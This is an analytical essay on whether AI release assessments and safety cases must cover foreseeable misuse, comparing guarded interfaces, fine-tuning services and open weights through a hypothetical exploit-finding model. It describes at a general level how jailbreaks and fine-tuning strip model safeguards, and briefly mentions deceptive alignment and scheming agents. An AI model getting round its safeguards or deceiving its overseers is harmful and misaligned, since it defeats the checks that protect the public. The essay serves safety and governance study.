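# Whether AI safety cases and release assessments must cover foreseeable misuse such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking

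## What a release assessment is, and how misuse can enter it

A release assessment is any documented evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model's risks that its developer makes before releasing the model. The companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, commonly publish test results of this kind alongside new models. A general-purpose model that helps an engineer find a flaw in her company's software can also help an intruder find it, and many people work hard to get models to do what developers trained them to refuse. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much of this misuse an assessment must cover.

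A system's intended purpose is the use its developer says it built the system for. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that one can predict from how people or other systems behave.

### The parts of a safety case

The most demanding kind of release assessment is the safety case, in which the developer argues, with evidence for each step, that its system is safe enough for one stated kind of deployment. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and carmakers, hospitals and others adopted it later. Much of the later literature on AI safety cases starts from *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

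In their worked sketch, the objective, or top claim, is that the system poses no unacceptable risk. A risk is unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones which, if all true, imply it. Each smaller claim rests on evidence, such as test results, expert judgement or reports from red teams (people who attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. In the sketch, the model has a trillion parameters, anyone with a free online account can use it, and an AI assistant watches for suspected violations and flags them to staff. The system counts as unsafe until the developer has shown otherwise, and a reviewer checks that the smaller claims together imply the top one and that the evidence supports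 them.

The sketch uses an inability argument: the model is safe because it cannot do the harmful task even when fully elicited. Elicitation means that testers try to draw out the most a model can do, so that a test does not understate its abilities. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be enough for a real system.

The top claim in this sketch is about outcomes, so on the plainer reading it covers a thousand deaths whether a malfunction or a malicious user caused them, although one could reply that in the second case the user, not the system, caused the deaths. On that reading, a developer who wants to exclude misuse has to do so by narrowing the scope.

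A system card is a looser document that a developer publishes with a model to describe what the model can do, how it performed in tests and what safety features it has. Readers mostly have to work out for themselves whether the test results show that the release is safe enough, although Buhl and colleagues think that system cards arguably contain inability arguments already. A safety framework is a company-wide policy fixed in advance of any particular model.

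Risk reports fall somewhere in between. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July commits the company to publishing one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models together. Each report must set out the threat models (the specific ways in which a model might cause catastrophe), the risk that remains after mitigation, and the reasons for thinking the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February resembles a safety case in form, because it argues about sabotage by AI systems through a series of numbered claims. The timing differs, however, because a model may be on sale for months before a risk report covers it. Anthropic does promise a separate analysis whenever it deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the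 Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomed the added transparency but noted that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

Feakins and colleagues, writing from a safety engineering perspective, argue that a safety case should be developed alongside the system, from the first design decision to retirement, whereas AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model at deployment. They give the example of an aircraft engine, which is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its development. Test flights without a crash are only one part of the case. They acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss updating a case over a system's life. Starting early gives developers more ways to address misuse. A developer who first considers weapons-related misuse when the model is finished can test it and add safeguards, but one who starts earlier can also change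 the training so that the model learns less of the dangerous material.

### Why the deployment context fixes the scope

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard, which requires the case to show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". A pump in a chemical plant has a narrow application and environment, and the operator controls both. A general-purpose model may have no particular application. Buhl and colleagues therefore interpret a model's context of use mainly as who can access the model and how, and they expect it often to be broad, with many users asking for whatever they like.

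The claim "safe for these users, through this interface" can be true when "safe whatever anyone does with it" is false, and evidence for the first may have no bearing on the second.

Buhl and colleagues say the scope of a safety case should state whether the developer will release the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model) or only let people send it requests. The scope should also specify which later changes the case already allows for, such as further training or wider access, and which require a new case. It should list assumptions, for example that a certain safeguard resists jailbreaking, and name uses the case does not cover, such as medical diagnosis.

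This gives the drafter a lot of power. If the scope assumes that the safeguard holds, the argument can be valid but become worthless once somebody posts a way around the safeguard. Buhl and colleagues provide two checks. Reviewers should ask whether the assumptions are reasonable, and a footnote adds that the case "may need to address" how the developer will prevent out-of-scope use. Most of the disagreement about misuse is over whether a case must address this.

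### Four routes to misuse

Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harmful use of a capable model, such as trained refusal, classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), monitoring, and account bans. People who want to misuse the model can get past these safeguards in several ways, which differ in how much control the developer keeps.

Some people use a model maliciously without altering or tricking it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes abuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. In each case, the company tries to measure the uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it, and looks at the speed, scale and depth of the harm. The developer can still read the logs, close the account and change the model's behaviour. But this misuse is hard to recognise, because a request to debug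 a script looks much the same whoever sends it.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards without changing its weights. Most jailbreaks work for only one or two requests, but a universal jailbreak works for a whole class of harmful requests. As long as the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can fix the vulnerability once for all users.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. Many customers want it for legitimate reasons, such as teaching a model the vocabulary of contract law. When the developer sells it as a service, the customer uploads examples and the developer runs the training and hosts the result. The developer can inspect the examples, turn the job down, and keep its classifiers running around the altered model, but it can no longer be sure that the model will refuse what it refused in testing. *A Multi-Tiered AI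 Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments in which Zhan and colleagues removed the protections of a closed model through its own fine-tuning service, and Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training. So a customer with no bad intent may get a less guarded model than the one the developer assessed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that any model whose developer offers fine-tuning access is exposed to this risk.

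Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so fine-tuning happens on machines the developer doesn't control. A person other than the original developer who alters a model and uses it or passes it on is called a downstream modifier. The developer sees no logs of this person's activity and has no account to ban. Hosting sites can take copies down, which stops casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a motivated person can find or keep a copy elsewhere, and that nobody has to install the developer's later fixes. Filters outside the model offer little help because, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes, users can trivially disable them. The developer therefore has to take nearly all of its measures against misuse before release.

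### One model, three releases

Suppose a developer has trained a model, Model V, that reads source code, finds flaws an attacker could exploit and, on request, writes a program that exploits them. It is meant to help software companies find flaws in their own products before attackers do. The developer has trained Model V to refuse to attack software the user does not own, has added an external classifier and monitors accounts for suspicious patterns. The developer can release Model V in three ways.

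| Release of Model V | What a misuser can do | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded interface | Pass off a target's code as their own; jailbreak the model | Read logs, ban accounts, repair the model and the classifier for everyone at once |
| Interface with a fine-tuning service | Pass off a target's code as their own; jailbreak the model; upload training examples that wear down its refusals | Read logs, ban accounts, make repairs, screen the uploaded examples, refuse or delete a fine-tuned version |
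| Open weights | Run the model with no classifier; train away the refusals; train it to attack better; pass the altered copy to others | Ask hosting sites to remove copies; publish a corrected version that users may ignore |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides access into more levels than the table does, from models nobody outside the company can use to models released with their training data and code. For misuse, the largest differences are probably those in the table.

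Suppose a capable red team spends a month on Model V and fails to get a single working exploit past the classifier. This is good evidence that the guarded interface resists this kind of misuse. It applies to the fine-tuning service only if the same classifier also screens the versions that customers have trained, and if those versions have not learned to phrase their answers in ways the classifier misses. It shows almost nothing about the open-weight release, because the misuser will not run the classifier. Jailbreaking also matters less for the open-weight release, because someone who can retrain the model has little need to jailbreak it, though jailbreaking remains easier for people who lack the skill to retrain it.

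The sketch safety case has a similar problem with open weights. Buhl and colleagues include a margin for later improvement, which covers a year's gains from better prompting and tools as well as a certain amount of extra training. They require a new safety case once that margin is used up. A developer who finds it used up can restrict access to a model behind an interface until the new case is written, but can't restrict access to weights that are already public.

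Theft of a model's weights can also turn a guarded release into something like an open one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it describes the most capable closed models as attractive targets. A safety case for the guarded interface therefore depends partly on the company's computer security.

### What an assessment can do about a misuse

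The people writing an assessment can exclude any one of these misuses, test the model's bare capability for it, test the safeguards against it, or estimate the harm it would cause.

Excluding misuse takes the least work. The developer of Model V writes that the product is for auditing one's own code, that other uses breach the terms, and that the assessment does not consider them. This is honest as long as the reader notices how small the remaining claim is. If a reviewer then asks how the developer will prevent other uses, as the footnote in Buhl and colleagues suggests a reviewer might, the developer has to discuss its safeguards after all.

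A capability test measures what the model could do for someone who had defeated its safeguards. If the model could do nothing dangerous, the way past the safeguards hardly matters, and one test covers jailbreaking and the other ways past them, provided that the testers have also allowed for what further training might add. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to rest on results of this kind, and expect the approach to stop working as models improve. It already doesn't work for Model V, which is designed to find and exploit flaws.

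The next step is to test the safeguards, usually by paying people to try to break them. AISI counts a well-motivated red team's failure as evidence, provided someone also shows that the team was skilled enough for its failure to be informative. Anthropic's policy recommends that the whole industry adopt a version of this for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Under this recommendation, developers of such models should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether they use the product or steal the weights. The top claim is therefore about misuse, and supporting it will probably require a strong case that jailbreaks cannot reliably get around the restrictions.

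The most ambitious approach is to estimate the harm. For Model V, this would mean guessing how many people would try to misuse it, how many would get past its safeguards, how much further each would get with the model than without it, and how much damage would result. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) bases such a calculation on safeguard tests. The paper describes its uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but still more useful than no model. It also warns that combining many cautious assumptions can raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. An estimate can cover absolute risk or marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing tools and models already make possible. If attackers can already download something nearly as good as Model V, the marginal risk may be small while the absolute risk is large.

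The main positions on misuse differ over when a developer may exclude it from the assessment. Some hold that the assessment must cover every misuse the developer could reasonably foresee, including jailbreaks and fine-tuning, even if the terms of use forbid it. Opponents hold that the developer should answer only for the intended purpose and leave misuse to the misusers, downstream modifiers, the businesses that deploy the model, and the law. Others would require the assessment to cover a misuse only if its marginal risk, meaning the risk the release would add, exceeds a set amount.

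## The case for covering foreseeable misuse

Some specialists in risk management consider the principle of covering foreseeable misuse settled but neglected in practice. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, write that "decision-makers must look beyond intended uses" and include foreseeable misuse in the scope of an assessment. They report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and they classify this problem as a failure to apply what experts already agree on. That classification assumes too much agreement, because people who want assessments limited to the intended purpose reject the principle itself.

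The arguments for covering foreseeable misuse come mainly from papers on safety cases and from comments on NIST AI 800-1, draft guidance on misuse that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2024. One comment, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is by Schuett, Williams and three colleagues, who all worked at GovAI but wrote in their own names. Three of the five also co-wrote the safety-case paper by Buhl and colleagues, so the two texts are not independent support. Another comment is from two nonprofits, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), which advocates for civil rights in digital matters, and Data & Society, which studies the social effects of technology.

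### Where the gravest harm comes from

The simplest argument starts from the premise that an assessment should account for the main ways a release could cause severe harm. The severe harms that worry people most about frontier models are biological or chemical weapons and large cyberattacks, which people mostly cause deliberately. An assessment that covers only intended use therefore leaves out most of the risk.

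Buhl and colleagues support the first premise by insisting that a safety case be about outcomes, so it isn't enough for a developer to show that it followed a design standard or ran the best available tests. The argument also extends to altered models. NIST took its definition of a dual-use foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose model with dangerous as well as useful abilities) from a 2023 presidential order. As Schuett and colleagues quote it, the definition includes models that someone could easily modify to be good at dangerous tasks.

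The second premise is the weaker one. None of these papers measures how much of the total risk comes from misuse, so "most" is a guess. Buhl and colleagues also worry about systems that act on their own and become hard to control. The worked example in Feakins and colleagues gives deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, the same space as weapons. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues thought that few models, if any, posed serious risks, though that is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

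However, the argument holds even if misuse doesn't account for most of the risk of catastrophe. If it accounts for even a third, a developer who ignores it can't conclude that the release is safe enough. The more serious gap is that the argument shows only that somebody should assess misuse, not that the developer should do so before release.

### What the developer knows, and when

The NIST draft gives a reason for developers to assess misuse. Schuett and colleagues quote it and keep it almost unchanged in their suggested rewording. Initial developers "contribute most to determining how their models are made available", as well as the models' capabilities and safeguards. If the party with the most control over a risk should assess it, then developers should assess misuse, because they have the most control before release.

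The developer knows the model best, as people often point out, but CDT and Data & Society note that the risk also depends on who can get access to it, what those people want, what money and knowledge they already have, and how well society can absorb the harm. Training the model gives an engineer no special insight into these factors. The two organizations want developers to consult social scientists, public health experts and groups that represent likely victims. A red team made up only of experts in sophisticated cyberattacks, for example, might never try ordinary phishing.

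They also doubt that developers will interpret their own results fairly. Test results are often ambiguous, and a company's staff have strong incentives to prefer the interpretation that makes the risk look small. Even well-intentioned experts can be biased this way. The developer is best placed to test the model but not to judge what the results mean, so the premise about knowledge is the weakest part of this argument. CDT and Data & Society want developers to take ambiguous results to outside experts.

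The premise about timing is much stronger, because only the developer can change the model before it is released. Others also depend on what the developer tells them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, 2026) imagine a company whose robots work alongside people and which wants an AI coding agent to write its product code. To argue that this is safe, the company has to cover the agent as well as the robots. Barrett and colleagues conclude that customers would benefit from component safety cases, which cover the general-purpose model and can be built into a customer's own safety case, and that frontier developers do not currently provide them. Their example concerns an agent that schemes against its users, but a customer worried about misuse would need the developer's help just as much.

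CDT and Data & Society ask developers to tell customers how fragile a model's safeguards are. They warn that ordinary prompting techniques, such as showing the model a few worked examples or asking it to reason step by step, can weaken those safeguards, as harmless fine-tuning can. A business that doesn't know this may accidentally make its product easier to misuse. Schuett and colleagues hope that safety cases will give similar information by stating the conditions under which a model no longer counts as safe from misuse.

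This is a good reason for developers to test for misuse and publish what they find, even if one thinks the businesses deploying a model should bear most of the responsibility, but it is a weaker reason to let developers decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. CDT and Data & Society themselves cite research showing that tests of a model on its own often fail to predict the risks of products built on it. A tendency to flatter users may be a fair sign of manipulative ability in a general model, but it matters little in an app that sets reminders.

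### Weights that nobody can recall

The argument from timing applies more strictly to open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall the weights or keep safeguards on them after release. An assessment can therefore affect the release only if it is done beforehand, and it has to consider the model with its safeguards removed.

Schuett and colleagues add that the developer of an open model cannot stop particular people, such as terrorists, from using it. They recommend that developers consider alternatives to open release, assess risks more extensively before opening a highly capable model, and not open a model more capable than any existing one. They don't consider openness a mistake in general, because open models help research, let outsiders check on companies and spread control more widely. For these reasons, they want NIST to adapt some practices for open developers.

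The premise that open releases are irreversible is hard to dispute. It is easier to challenge the unstated premise that an assessment can reach a useful conclusion about models that strangers have altered. If it can't, a duty to cover fine-tuning would either ban open weights in effect or require only that developers admit they don't know the risks. CDT and Data & Society worry about the first outcome. They say the NIST draft could be read as requiring developers either to fix every misuse risk in the model itself or not to release it, even though some risks have no adequate safeguard yet. They want developers to be able to release a model with such a risk if its benefits clearly outweigh the risk, and mention open weights in particular.

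The argument is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's servers, where repairs reach everyone, but it still applies because a repair can't undo an attack that has already succeeded. How much this matters depends on how much harm a single successful attack could do. It is tolerable to learn about a jailbreak from one fraudulent email, but not from one engineered pathogen.

### Who sets the exam

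A developer who has to assess a model only for its declared purpose can make the assessment easier by describing that purpose more narrowly, without changing the model or who will use it. Supporters of covering foreseeable misuse conclude that the scope of the assessment must depend on what people will predictably do with the model, which the developer doesn't control.

The suspicion behind this argument has some support. Ziosi and colleagues warn that where schemes sort AI systems into categories, companies may game the definitions to escape regulation. They also warn that general-purpose models fit such categories badly anyway. Feakins and colleagues use the safety engineers' term "paper safety" for safety cases that only rubber-stamp a decision. Such a case would be easy to write if the declared purpose excluded every awkward use.

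But the premises don't fully support this conclusion. A developer required to cover foreseeable misuse still chooses which misuses count as foreseeable, which attackers to consider, how skilled to assume they are, and how much harm counts as severe. It has to give reasons for these choices, which a reviewer can challenge, and that is a real improvement over a bare statement of purpose. Yet the developer still largely decides what the assessment tests, unless someone else supplies the list of misuses or can add to it.

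### What safety engineers find wrong with existing cases

Feakins and colleagues raise the same problem about AI safety cases in general. They write that safety engineering always begins by describing the system and its context, then identifying hazards, or potential sources of harm. AI researchers instead start from a few dangerous capabilities, and they disagree about what to include. In an early and influential paper on AI safety cases, Clymer and colleagues count only catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Buhl and colleagues use a broader scope that includes a model's ability to help create weapons.

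In their preprint, Feakins and colleagues show why a cut-off by size is awkward. Engineers already recognise a system that pursues a badly specified goal as a hazard. But it is unclear whether this becomes a hazardous event only once the damage reaches billions of dollars, or once somebody could reasonably foresee a certain number of deaths, and it is unclear who decides. The same problem arises for misuse. If someone uses Model V to extort money from one dental practice, the damage is far below any catastrophic threshold, but if ten thousand people do it, the total may be above the threshold.

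They also criticise how some cases use evidence. In one template for arguing that a model cannot assist cyberattacks, the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. This omission matters a great deal for misuse because only an argument can connect a test of Model V to a jailbroken or retrained version of it.

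Their own sketch shows what they would do instead. The top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a stated context, and their examples of catastrophic impact include irreversible physical damage from malicious use. Under the heading of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the developer has to show adequate controls at three stages:

- During development, it filters dangerous material out of the training data.
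- At deployment, it trains the model to refuse, records how many hours red teams needed to find a jailbreak, checks who its users are, and gives fine-tuning access only to identified organisations.
- After deployment, it monitors what the model produces.

The safety case therefore includes jailbreaking and fine-tuning among the things the developer must control. But the sketch leaves the numbers blank, and most of its later controls depend on the model being behind an interface. If the weights were open, little besides the filtering would remain.

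The critique by Feakins and colleagues has limits. It covers thirteen documents, including the example safety case for safeguards against misuse that AISI researchers co-wrote. That case is entirely about misuse, so the complaint about narrow hazards applies to it less than to the papers on scheming. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge, against their own position, that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases separate from security cases, which deal with deliberate attack, and have found it hard to transfer methods between the two. They raise this against a proposal for a "national security safety case", but it applies to misuse in general. Jailbreakers reuse whatever worked last time, unlike accidental hazards such as birds hitting aircraft engines. The long record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation therefore supports covering misuse less strongly than it supports covering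 malfunction.

### Which misuses, and whose models

Commenters on the NIST draft agreed that developers should assess misuse, but some wanted to broaden its scope and others to narrow it. The draft covered intentional misuse involving weapons, cyberattacks, deception, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. It explicitly excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination (a model's confident false statements). CDT and Data & Society called the exclusion a significant oversight.

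CDT and Data & Society warn that a user might jailbreak or fine-tune a model to discriminate on purpose, for example by spreading stereotypes or denying resources to a group. They cite researchers who bypassed a model's safeguards by interfering with how it picks its next word, and got it to respond to a request for a video game that rewards violence against minorities. The example shows that such misuse is possible, but not that it does much damage. CDT and Data & Society expect deliberate discrimination to be at least as common as the misuse on NIST's list. They may well be right, but a developer with limited staff could reasonably put rare mass-casualty attacks first.

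Their other reason holds however one ranks the harms. Even the misuses on NIST's list affect some groups more than others, so a developer who cares only about those misuses will still choose worse safeguards by ignoring the differences. Intimate images made without consent mostly target women and LGBTQ people. Automated filters for training data remove images of LGBTQ people disproportionately often, so a tool for detecting abusive images might fail the people it should protect.

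Schuett and colleagues were more concerned about burdening developers whose models pose little risk. They estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models of the size the draft described, and found it unclear which of these were good enough at dangerous tasks to fall under the guidance. They wanted NIST to say which models were clearly included or excluded, while leaving some ambiguity in between. Under their proposal, only developers of the most capable models, such as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, would have to prepare a safety case before deployment. Others could use a lighter version, with fewer and less detailed descriptions of possible attackers. They accepted that computing power is an imperfect proxy for capability, and suggested extending parts of the guidance to specialised tools for biological design.

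These requests are mostly compatible, since one concerns the kinds of harm and the other the kinds of model. A long list of misuses can go with a short assessment for weak models. But the requests conflict over image-only models. Schuett and colleagues give these as an example of what NIST could exclude, because they are not useful across a wide range of contexts. Yet they are well suited to producing intimate pictures of real people, one of the misuses the draft covered. Training compute is a poor guide to whether a model can be used for this kind of abuse, though it may be a tolerable guide to whether a model can help with a weapon.

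They also differ on what should follow from a bad result. Schuett and colleagues would have developers deploy a model only if it lacks the dangerous capabilities or has adequate safeguards. CDT and Data & Society would allow some releases with unmanaged risks, provided that the developer documents how it weighed them against the benefits. They would require this documentation because they expect developers to overestimate the benefits. The two positions may be closer in practice, since Schuett and colleagues accept weighing harms against benefits as one way to set a threshold.

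## The case for assessing intended use and leaving misuse to others

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main argument for leaving misuse to others in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. A developer can describe the use it intends, but to assess misuse it has to guess what strangers plan to do, and other people are often better placed to stop them.

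### What the model cannot see

Their clearest example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email to get the reader to open a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which is not in the model's input. The only way to guarantee that a model never helps a phisher is to have it refuse to write any emails.

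An attacker can also build something harmful out of harmless parts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attack that scans social media profiles, picks out employees who have shared personal details, writes to them, and then logs into their accounts with the passwords it collects. They say that none of these tasks is malicious in itself, which seems wrong about the last one but is true of the others. Only the attacker's own code connects the tasks. Similarly, someone producing disinformation can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. The 2024 essay cites research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times as much as false ones did.

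None of this requires a jailbreak, so fixing every jailbreak would not prevent it. Developers could give the model more context, for instance by letting it read a user's personal data, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this would reduce security. It would break the rule that software should have no more access than it needs and give thieves something new to steal.

This is a strong argument against relying on trained refusal. A developer can't show that a model is safe from misuse by showing that it refuses bad requests, because many of the requests that matter don't look bad. The argument is much weaker against capability tests, because the testers know their goal and supply the context that the model lacks. If they ask Model V, the flaw-finding model from the earlier example, twenty innocent-looking questions about a piece of code and end up with a working break-in, they have learned that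 the model can be misused this way, even though the questions didn't reveal their purpose.

Narayanan and Kapoor more or less accept this. They want to keep red teaming but change its purpose. Since any model can be misused, they think testers should find out how much further the best current models let attackers go, so that defenders have early warning. They also want outsiders to lead the work, because a developer that builds the most powerful attack it can may discover that its model is useful to hackers and that it can't prevent this, so it is better off not finding out. Their essay therefore supports an assessment of misuse led by outsiders, with results that go mainly to defenders, and gives little support to assessing only the intended use.

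Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions. They accept that models should refuse to make sexual images of children, because those images are harmful whatever anyone does with them. The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Since both sides accept some safety measures in the model, they differ mostly over how many exceptions there are.

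### Defences where the attack lands

If the model can't tell good uses from bad, the main defences have to be downstream, where attackers use its output. Defences against phishing include email filters, lists of dangerous web addresses, browser protections and staff training, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that information about making pathogens is already on the internet. An attacker still has to obtain materials, grow cultures without killing them or becoming infected, and spread the result, so suppliers and laboratories have several chances to notice the attempt.

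But email filters are an unusually encouraging example. They became good over a couple of decades because fraudsters kept trying and most of the filters' failures did little harm. A defence against an engineered pathogen can't be improved through repeated attacks in this way, and it has to be ready before the first serious attempt.

It is also unclear whether these defences exist yet. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan propose measures against biological attack that others largely still have to introduce or improve, such as screening orders for synthetic biology products, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. They call the US government's record on such work underwhelming. They may be right about where the defences should be, but a developer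 deciding whether to release a model next month needs to know which ones already exist.

Mistakes at several points could contribute to a catastrophe. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* looks for errors by developers, distributors and governments that might contribute to such an attack. Its predictions and hypothetical scenarios can't show how likely an attack is, but it clearly doesn't assume that only downstream actors matter.

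### Computers, cars and drugs

Narayanan and Kapoor compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The comparison holds in one important respect, which is that a computer maker sells a general-purpose device without knowing what the buyer will do with it. Hardly anyone would want the maker to prove before the sale that no fraudster will ever own one. People rely instead on laws against fraud and on banks that check suspicious payments.

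The comparison with a laptop doesn't hold for a model that stays on the developer's servers. A company that hosts a model receives every request and can close the account, whereas a laptop seller doesn't see what the buyer types. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves count this as a notable safety advantage of closed models. An analyst who reviews hundreds of requests from one account can often see a purpose that isn't clear from any single request. *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had misused Claude, in some cases in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

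An open-weight model is more like the laptop, because its developer can't see how it is used after release. But the developer also has the fewest chances to act by then, so the analogy fits best where the argument for testing before release is strongest.

Makers of ordinary tools have to think about some misuse too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* is broadly sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor. It argues that good governance should start from the harm, and criticises AI safety cases for starting from a model's capabilities and then working out how these might lead to harm. It wants the businesses that deploy AI to assess particular uses, but it also says that engineers must account for foreseeable uses, including prohibited ones. It gives the example of carmakers, who have to account for "ordinary abuse" whether or not a law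 or contract forbids it. This precedent probably covers the driver who speeds better than the one who uses the car as a weapon, so it supports a duty to consider careless and routine misuse more strongly than a duty to consider terrorism.

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, once wanted something like the US Food and Drug Administration for software. He gives up this idea in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) because the agency approves a drug for one or more intended uses, while people may use a general-purpose model for many things. His reason also counts against assessing only intended use. If a model has no particular purpose, its developer either assesses almost every use or picks a purpose just for the assessment.

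### Answering for what strangers do

Much of the appeal of this position comes from fairness. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2026 that restricting what AI companies can release burdens firms whose tools others might misuse, rather than the malicious people who do the harm. It also takes useful tools away from the public in order to stop a small number of bad actors.

Open-source developers feel this strongly because they let strangers copy and change their work without asking. If someone runs a fraudulent website on Drupal, Buytaert says, the site's owner is responsible, and the use of Drupal's code doesn't by itself make the project responsible. GitHub (2024), which hosts much of the world's open-source code, made a related point in a submission to the US government. It wanted evaluation and regulation to focus on the whole AI system, because the tools someone connects to a model and the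 safety changes they make help determine what it can do.

Nobody can answer for every later change, but Drupal does accept duties for what it controls. When someone privately reports a security flaw, Drupal's team keeps it secret while preparing a fix, then publishes the fix and tells site owners to upgrade. This works because site owners want to be secure. A person who has downloaded a model to attack others has no reason to install a safer version, so the developer of an open-weight model can rely less on later fixes than Drupal can.

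Giving something away doesn't remove the duty to take care. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that a special exception for open-source AI would revive a discredited legal theory that charities need not pay for the harm they cause. Under Choi's argument, developers would owe due care, which is much less than being responsible for whatever strangers do with their models.

Buytaert proposes dividing responsibility according to control. The model's developer would be responsible for training, testing and the decision to release, and the site that distributes the weights for showing where they came from and checking the files. A business that builds a product with the model would be responsible for what data and tools the model can reach and which actions need a person's approval, and users would be responsible for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where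 carmakers certify that their vehicles meet government standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many American states a victim can sue a bar that served a visibly drunk customer.

Other industries divide responsibility in similar ways. *The factory gate fallacy* (2026), an essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, points out that airlines must run their own safety management even though Boeing and Airbus build the aircraft. It also cites US guidance from 2011 that makes banks manage the risk of errors and misuse in the financial models they use, including those they buy. These duties come on top of the maker's, so Boeing must still design a safe aircraft.

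The essay also gives a reason to doubt that downstream businesses are ready. It cites banking figures showing that 70 per cent of firms already use AI agents in some capacity, while fewer than 12 per cent describe their governance strategy as well defined and resourced. Even a well-prepared business can't run some of the necessary tests. A hospital that reaches Model V through an interface can't switch off the developer's safeguards to test the model without them. It also can't see attacks on other customers, which the essay concedes are visible only to whoever runs the whole service. Dividing responsibility by control therefore leaves the developer with much of the work on misuse and doesn't justify leaving misuse out of the assessment.

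### Adequate safeguards and other people's jailbreaks

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, has a more specific proposal about who should answer for misuse. It published the proposal in April 2026, when EU lawmakers were considering a ban on AI systems that produce sexualised deepfakes of real people without their consent. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) support the ban but want it to apply only to providers and deployers who lack adequate safeguards. Since nobody can rule out jailbreaking, they would not ban a system whose safeguards people can bypass only with considerable effort. If a third party builds on a model and removes its safeguards, they would hold that party liable and apply the ban to the new system.

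The paper does not leave misuse to others. It calls for safeguards that are as stringent as possible, both in the model and in how it handles users' requests. It says providers or deployers should test these safeguards regularly, strengthen them where necessary, and give users a way to report weaknesses. A provider could hardly claim that its system takes considerable effort to bypass if it had never tried to bypass it. So although the paper is about liability after misuse, a provider would have to gather evidence about misuse to get the protection the paper offers.

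The proposal is harder to apply to open weights. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann worry about driving out open-source developers, and want extra protection for those who take reasonable precautions. But they don't define "considerable effort". If a stranger can remove a model's safeguards in an afternoon, one could say that the stranger is liable for removing them, or that the safeguards were never adequate. The paper supports the first answer more directly, but that answer would let a developer satisfy the rule with safeguards it knows won't last.

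Deepfakes also test the claim that models lack context. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed intimate images made without consent as an exception to their rule, then withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person in the picture has consented. They still think it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, because this burdens legitimate users much less than blocking all emails would. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann also suggest requiring apps to obtain the consent of any real person they depict, except in art and satire. The app would then supply the missing context, provided that it did more than ask the user to tick a box.

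### The cost to legitimate users

A developer worried about the worst users may make its model less useful to everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor say that to be sure a model couldn't help a bioterrorist, a developer would have to make it refuse to help with any bioengineering, because most of a bioterrorist's questions would be general ones about synthetic biology.

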